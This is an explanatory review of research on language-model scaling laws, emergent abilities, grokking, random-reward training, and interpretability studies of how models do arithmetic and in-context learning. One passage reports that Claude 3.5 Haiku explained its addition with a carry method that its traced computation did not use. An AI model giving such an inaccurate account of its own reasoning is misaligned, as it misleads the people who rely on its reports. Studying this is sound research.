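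DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.94. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, used about the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its terms are 0.052 and 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.99. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, despite its having a quarter of the parameters, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. The largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, so these predictions were extrapolations.

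Returns diminish quickly. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted the same results in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37.

Both terms are power laws, meaning that multiplying N or D by a fixed factor always shrinks the term by the same proportion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a popular explanation that the loss takes this form because the data contains power laws. Text has many, such as Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from Zipf's law in steps. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, under which the number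 of different words grows as a power of the length of the text. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, under which the information in a passage also grows as a power of its length. A scaling law then follows when data, parameters and computation are limited. Each step needs its own assumptions, and it remains unclear why language should satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis.

Critics of learning mechanics complained that nobody could calculate the exponents in advance. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so for one limited case, where data is the bottleneck. Their formula uses two measurements of a body of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. Roughly, more data reveals fainter correlations,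 so a model can use words further back. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the exponents of two kinds of model they trained from scratch on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Both collections are small and uniform compared with a commercial model's training data, and the theory does not cover the size term.

Attempts to extend scaling laws to scores on particular tasks, reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), have given much noisier and less reliable results. One reason is that post-training can change a score substantially without any change in pretraining, and another is that some scores appear to jump as models scale up.

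### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such an ability can't be predicted by extending the curve of the smaller models' scores. Wei and Tay's team collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters, and they needed 175 billion for four or five digits. On another test, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But PaLM, a Google model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

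Current models do these tasks easily. The dispute still matters because it bears on whether developers can predict new abilities, including dangerous ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A model with a loss of ℓ on a token gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). An exact-match score counts an answer of k tokens as correct only if every token is right, which happens with probability p^k if errors on different tokens are independent. The table shows the result for a five-token answer.

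| Accuracy per token | Average number of right tokens | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

On a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 adds one correct token on average but quadruples the exact-match rate. At 0.2, a model would get the whole answer right about once in 3,000 tries, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

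Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. When they still required an exact match but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

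This explains the arithmetic results well but has some weaknesses as a general account. Errors on different tokens are not really independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and drawing a smooth curve after the results are in is easier than forecasting one. An answer with four of its five digits right is also of little use to someone who needs the correct sum.

### Loss thresholds and random seeds

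Later experiments found jumps that do not depend on how performance is scored. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same body of text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold on MMLU remained when the researchers instead measured the probability of the right option, which changes continuously.

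The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, but the pattern may be more general. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes had about the same loss when they learned to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt, except for the smallest model on one measure. Thresholds of this kind help explain why LLaMA-13B, a later model with better data, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters. But a developer finds a threshold only by training a model past it, so thresholds give little warning.

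Whether a network gains an ability can also depend on chance. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

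Suppose that 30% of networks succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after that. A developer who trains one network of each size is more likely to see two failures and then a success than any other result. Although 30% of the smallest networks have the ability, the developer could easily conclude that it requires the largest size. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size, since no network with only one layer succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

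The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values and trained it further on news articles and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near zero because they could not give an answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all reached about that level or better. Much of the sudden improvement evidently came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format.

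Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a series of open models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training), and compared ten random seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did, and when they learned it varied widely with the seed. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints.

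The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When the researchers copied 16 attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence that something in the network changes abruptly. It is compatible with the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues, because a harsh score can exaggerate some jumps even if others are real.

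### Grokking

The most striking delays in learning come from very small networks. In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Five divided by two is 51, for example, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is five more than 97. The researchers wrote all 9,312 such problems in arbitrary symbols, trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest.

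The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. On problems it hadn't trained on, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this grokking. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, discusses this late, sharp rise alongside the emergent abilities of large models.

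The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. In a similar task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the problems, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was the most effective way to make the network generalize from fewer examples.

The usual explanation is that such a network can fit its training data either by memorizing it or by learning a general rule. Memorizing is faster, but the rule fits the same data with smaller weights, so once the training error is close to zero, weight decay gradually moves the network toward the rule. Later inspection of the circuit inside a grokked network supports this explanation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extension to larger models, in which memorizing and generalizing circuits compete and the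 outcome depends on the size of the model and the amount of data.

Liu and colleagues lengthened or largely removed the delay in grokking by changing the size of the weights at the start of training, so the delay does not depend only on weight decay. Kumar and colleagues describe grokking as a late change from the lazy regime to the rich regime, in which the network starts to learn features.

Language models, by contrast, see most of their pretraining text only a few times and do not memorize all of it. Du and colleagues suggest a looser connection, in which a language model may already have fitted one pattern in its data, such as addition, while it is still far from fitting the rest.

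### Smooth loss as the sum of many skills

If abilities arrive suddenly, the smoothness of the average loss needs an explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that a network learns many separate skills, that it either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first.

Suppose that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that learning it removes a fixed amount of loss on those tokens. After the network has learned n skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

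Σ 1/k^(1+α), summed over all k > n, which is approximately 1/(α n^α)

This is a power law. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the size term of the scaling law has the exponent α. With an α of 0.34, doubling the parameters reduces that term by about 21%. The separate jumps disappear in the average because there are so many skills and most of them rarely matter.

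The hypothesis also predicts the exponent of the data term. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, n grows in proportion to D^(1/(1+α)), and the exponent is α/(1+α). An α of 0.34 gives 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. The agreement is poor with the re-fitted constants, where an α of 0.35 gives 0.26 but the measured exponent is 0.37.

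Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on several hundred artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. The network learned each puzzle suddenly, while the total loss followed an approximate power law. They also found that as Pythia models got larger, the loss fell abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others, perhaps because predicting those tokens takes several skills.

In a similar example from Baherwani and colleagues, a network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss fell in separate steps, one for each output bit the network learned, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random seed. When the researchers nudged the attention toward the right input bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once, so finding those bits had been the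 hard part.

In both cases, though, the researchers had built the task out of separate parts. The experiments show that many sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve, but not that knowledge of language divides into skills in this way. Nobody has a list of such skills to check this against.

### Mathematics scores and random rewards

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model in ways that have little to do with what the reward was meant to teach. When developers train a model on mathematics, they normally reward correct final answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several other reward rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

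| Rule for giving the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The answer appears in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random gave nearly three quarters of the improvement that rewarding correct answers gave. But random rewards and rewards for wrong answers usually had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

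The consistent effect of random rewards is surprising. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each question, then raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one round of training can move a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect. On balance, this makes likely tokens even more likely.

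In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this could strengthen the useful habit of writing Python code, which the model did in 65% of its answers though it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got part of the improvement without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the model's score to 64.4% but cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

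Wu and colleagues found another explanation, which is that Qwen had probably seen the test problems during training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. If so, making already likely tokens more likely could help the model retrieve memorized answers, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also hypothesizes.

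They then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random ones produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only mistakes quickly ruined its performance. In the original experiments too, the improvement mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, where rewards other than the correct one changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen scored much better from the start without the standard chat template around the question, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to a format.

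Leaked questions probably account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but they cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used generated arithmetic problems to compare two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of the main part of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, when developers switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

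This also counts against a third explanation, that stronger models benefit because they make fewer mistakes for random rewards to reinforce. Both checkpoints had the same mistakes reinforced but responded differently. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but when they removed it, no run went above 23%. The training apparently strengthened a way of responding to mathematics prompts that the model had already learned.

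The best runs are a poor guide to the typical effect. In one condition, a single run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of these gains as an open question, because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Researchers testing a new training method cannot conclude from one model's improvement on an old test that the model learned anything from the reward.

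### A network with an uneven grasp of its own task

The Qwen experiments are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows exactly what the model had learned beforehand. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial task in which every intermediate result has a correct value.

In each round the network sees a board with four records, each adding an amount to one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to compute the five sums. The upper layer is to predict whether the next board will be low, neutral or high, which depends only on the first slot's sum and a hidden mode. A first-slot sum of 12 or less makes a board low and switches the mode off. A sum of 24 or more makes it high and switches the mode on. Anything in between makes it neutral and leaves the mode unchanged. The next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of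 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the mode is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. To predict well, the network therefore needs the first sum and some memory of earlier boards.

Tsiokos trained small networks only on the upper layer and found that they also learned the lower layer, but unevenly. He measured this with a probe, a simple classifier used to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. Training raised the probe's accuracy on the first sum from 26–37% of boards to 97–98%. On the other four sums, which are not needed for the networks' prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%.

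The networks' predictions were also uneven. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, far below Tsiokos's limit of 0.01. But on sequences constructed so that neutral boards followed a high or low one, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The correct forecasts for the two modes are exactly 0.25 apart, so the networks were sometimes about as wrong as if they had mistaken one mode for the other.

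In a later series, Tsiokos checked three networks on all 24,435 possible sets of sums. The networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards, and 92% of these mistakes were close to a cutoff between categories.

Further experiments changed how the networks received the sums:

- Three networks learned to output the sums as well, but their predictions did not use that output. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Connecting the output to the prediction reduced this to 117, 43 and 39.
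- Networks that received the exact sums misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible value had its own input. When the sums came as ordinary numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
- Three networks that computed the sums perfectly in 1,555 test cases then trained on the prediction alone. After a single update, only 393, 5 and 518 cases were still exactly right.

A network can therefore contain the right information and still fail to use it, or lose it in later training. This explains only part of the unevenness. Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences and found 42 with errors above a set tolerance. In 20 of these, the network had also misread the current board, though the misreadings may not have caused all 20 failures. Another 3 involved its memory of earlier boards, and 19 had no identified cause. Some networks also failed the full set of tests when they received the exact sums.

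### Small experiments and frontier models

Tsiokos used only three networks for each condition, each with about 40,000 parameters. GPT-3 had more than four million times as many. An experiment on this scale can refute a general claim, such as that a low average error guarantees reliable answers, but it cannot establish why frontier models perform unevenly.

Average loss in large models is easier to predict from small models than most other results are. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But a training method's effect on a particular ability can reverse as models get larger. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which training on written instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. A laboratory with only small models might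 have abandoned the method. Other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design, so size was not the only factor.

Random variation is harder to study at full scale. Zhao and colleagues needed hundreds of networks to see that success and failure formed two groups, but a company that spends its budget on one large training run cannot tell whether another seed would have produced different abilities.

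A test can miss an ability that a finished model would show if prompted differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and do not yet know whether better forecasting methods will help.

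## What inspection of trained models shows

Tsiokos determined which sums his small networks had learned by using a probe to read them from the activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use probes and other tools on language models to try to find the computation that produces a particular answer. They have worked out a few mechanisms in detail, many of them for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer and compare the model's method with the one children learn at school.

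### Probes, features and interventions

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. Researchers train it on many prompts to recover some fact, then test it on new ones. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, did this with questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In seven open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases, although the models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Two of the models almost always named the second number, whatever its value. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), models often gave the right digits without the minus sign when the answer was negative, although probes on the last layer detected the sign almost perfectly.

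A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls for separate tests of whether a layer represents something and whether later layers rely on it.

A probe also finds only what the researcher looks for. Sparse dictionaries are a way of finding concepts without choosing them in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum:

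activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training penalizes using many features at once, so most z's are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment that split 512 neurons into as many as 100,000 features, one of which responded to mentions of God.

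To find out whether an activation affects the output, researchers change it and let the rest of the network run as usual. They may remove it (ablation) or replace it with its value from another prompt (patching). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step in its original answer, although they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

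### Modular addition by rotation

The most complete explanation of a trained network comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network saw 30% of all pairs of numbers and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly too. It had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle:

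1. The embedding converts each number a into the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two inputs with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network needs no extra step to subtract 113.
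3. For each possible answer c, the final weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct.
4. The network adds up these values for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

Using only one frequency would leave very little margin for error. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct answer, 37, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

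Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

Other networks do not always learn this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that had learned to add pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task, so even a complete explanation of one network may not hold for another.

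### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

A commercial model is too large for anyone to work through its weights in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) introduced a method that replaces some of a model's neurons with more interpretable features and traces how these features affect one another on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Because the replacement only approximates the model, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the original model.

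For 36 + 59, the trace showed two parallel paths. On one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got this result. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for that longer conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence about what it did. In this case the model gave its explanation after a one-word answer, but when a model writes out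 its working first, each step becomes input for the next and can affect the result.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count the years since 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

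In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found an even more piecemeal method in Llama3-8B and three other open models. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other problems to see which parts mattered. The circuit they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. Within it, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

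Each of these neurons responded to a pattern in the numbers rather than computing the answer, and many raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. One neuron, for example, raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 in subtraction problems. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to rules like this one.

Suppose a second rule favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours answers between 140 and 165. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, satisfies all three. Each rule applies to thousands of problems, so a modest number of rules can solve many problems that never appeared in training. But a rule may not respond when it should. If the third rule fails for this pair of numbers, 168 and 178 score as high as 158, and the model may get this problem wrong while solving problems with nearby numbers. This method can be highly accurate and still have gaps that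 a person's arithmetic would not.

The experiments support the general picture. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The explanation of the errors has weaker support. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected that the model might lack rules for them. The neurons' combined push toward the right answer was only slightly lower on those problems. These models read each number as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

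### Why models judged 9.11 larger than 9.9

In 2024 users noticed that several chatbots said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 higher, because 11 is larger than 9.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the error also depended on the prompt's layout. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrongly chose 9.11 over 9.8 in a chat layout but answered correctly in a plainer one. The study traced the difference to attention in layer 10. Copying the attention patterns from the plain layout into the chat layout always corrected the answer, and copying them the other way always caused the error. The study also concludes that the even-numbered attention heads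 do the comparing. This claim needs replication, because the numbering of heads has no obvious meaning in the architecture.

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studied the individual neurons involved in the same error. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Among the neurons that contributed to the wrong answer, their colleagues found some that responded to Bible verses and others to the attacks of September 11. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, just as 11 September comes after 8 September. When the researchers switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model compared decimals such as 9.8 and 9.11 more accurately.

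The three explanations are compatible. Tokenization may leave "9.11" open to being read as a decimal, a date or a verse, and the layout may influence which reading the model uses. But each study tested only its own part of this account.

### In-context learning

A language model can also pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. After "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", most models will continue with "slow". Researchers call this in-context learning, and they have proposed several mechanisms for it.

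The best understood mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. It needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions someone called Mira Quell and later reaches the word "Mira" again. The first head has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Quell" is marked "Mira". The second head attends to tokens marked with the current word, so it attends to "Quell" and raises the probability that "Quell" comes next. This is enough to continue the repeated sequences that Baherwani and colleagues used. Olsson and colleagues showed by ablation that induction heads did much of the in-context learning in small models. For large models, their evidence was mainly indirect. For example, the heads formed at the same point in training as the models got better at using earlier text.

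Copying cannot explain the example with opposites, because "slow" does not occur in the prompt. In 2023 Todd and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry a compact signal for the task, which they called a function vector. When they averaged the output of these heads over prompts with examples of opposites and added the result to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model often produced an opposite. Lindsey and colleagues similarly replaced the features for opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model then gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well as English.

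Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 2025. Removing the function-vector heads impaired learning from examples more, especially in larger models, and many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Copying may therefore be a step toward the more general mechanism.

A more ambitious proposal is that attention layers perform a form of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can perform exactly one such step for linear regression, and that small networks trained on this task learn to do so. Researchers disagree about whether language models trained on ordinary text do anything similar.

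### Fractured and entangled representations

Some researchers think that partial rules are a symptom of a general defect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. In a fractured representation, one concept, such as addition, is stored as several disconnected pieces for different contexts. In an entangled representation, parts that should be independent affect each other.

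Their main experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and one line of descent had led to a skull. The researchers used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them in very different ways. In the bred network, the left and right halves share their computation from early on, and changing certain single weights makes the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

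For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten instead of nine each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models use separate procedures in the two contexts. That is possible, but getting the same wrong answer in all three trials cannot show it, because GPT-3 could have a single procedure for addition and fail to pass it the right numbers when the sentence is about animals.

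The researchers anticipate most objections to the hypothesis. One is that the trained network might look orderly if we examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They tried this and still found disorder. Another is that more data might unify the pieces, as it may have done in GPT-4, which answers the question about animals correctly. They accept this but point out that a model might also improve by filling its gaps with more special rules, and that there will always be little data on new subjects.

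The skull is a harder problem for the hypothesis because the network was trained on only one picture. Training did not reward it for learning that skulls in general are symmetric, whereas people had guided the bred network through a series of symmetric ancestors. A language model is trained on the same concept in millions of contexts, which gives it much more reward for reusing what it learns.

Studies of language models give mixed evidence on whether models share one representation of a concept across the forms it appears in. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) found that models can learn parallel copies of a concept that appears in different forms, such as the same facts in English and Swahili. In small models, early learning of several languages was almost entirely separate. But Lindsey and colleagues found many features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that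 responded to the same content in English, French and Chinese, and found more of this overlap than in a smaller model. Both results could be true if sharing increases with size and training. Neither study tested little-documented subjects, where Kumar and colleagues expect the most fracture.

### How much the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their traces capture only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. It also takes as given the attention patterns, which were what mattered in the 9.11 case, so it cannot show why the model attends to one word and not another.

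An explanation may also fail on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews experiments in which one widely used method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts for a task, and others in which an explanation fitted the original prompts but not new ones. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and few findings have improved performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that most methods for finding circuits explain only one token at a time. The review considers these problems solvable but describes a clear gap between today's explanations and any guarantee of safety.

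Much of the work in 2026 is on making the methods more dependable. *Certified Circuits* offers a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same if a limited number of the examples used to find it change. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that, under certain assumptions, there is only one correct way to split activations into features. If the assumptions hold for real models, features should be more stable across dictionaries of different sizes than most researchers believe.

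Other projects aim to save labour. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for inspecting models, now offers tools that translate activations into ordinary text. It also offers the Assistant Axis for monitoring a model's character. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain the parts of 84 small circuits whose functions the researchers already knew. The agents produced useful explanations, but checking them reliably remained the main obstacle. Checking will be harder in a real model, where nobody has the correct explanation to compare with.

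### Whether inspection can predict failures

Most of these explanations came after the failure. Users found the 9.11 error before anyone looked for its cause, and Nikankin and colleagues could not have used their rules to list in advance the subtractions that Llama3-8B would get wrong. The fractured-representation hypothesis predicts that models will be weakest where data is scarce, but so do many other theories, and the hypothesis does not identify which particular questions a model will get wrong.

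Probes come closer to warning that a particular answer is wrong. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) found that they can estimate the number a model will write before it starts writing it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes recovered the correct result from Llama 3.2 3B with different accuracy on problems the model got right than on problems it got wrong. A developer could therefore flag an answer when it disagrees with the probe. The developer would first have to know which quantity to monitor, and would need problems with known answers to train the probe. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for legal advice.

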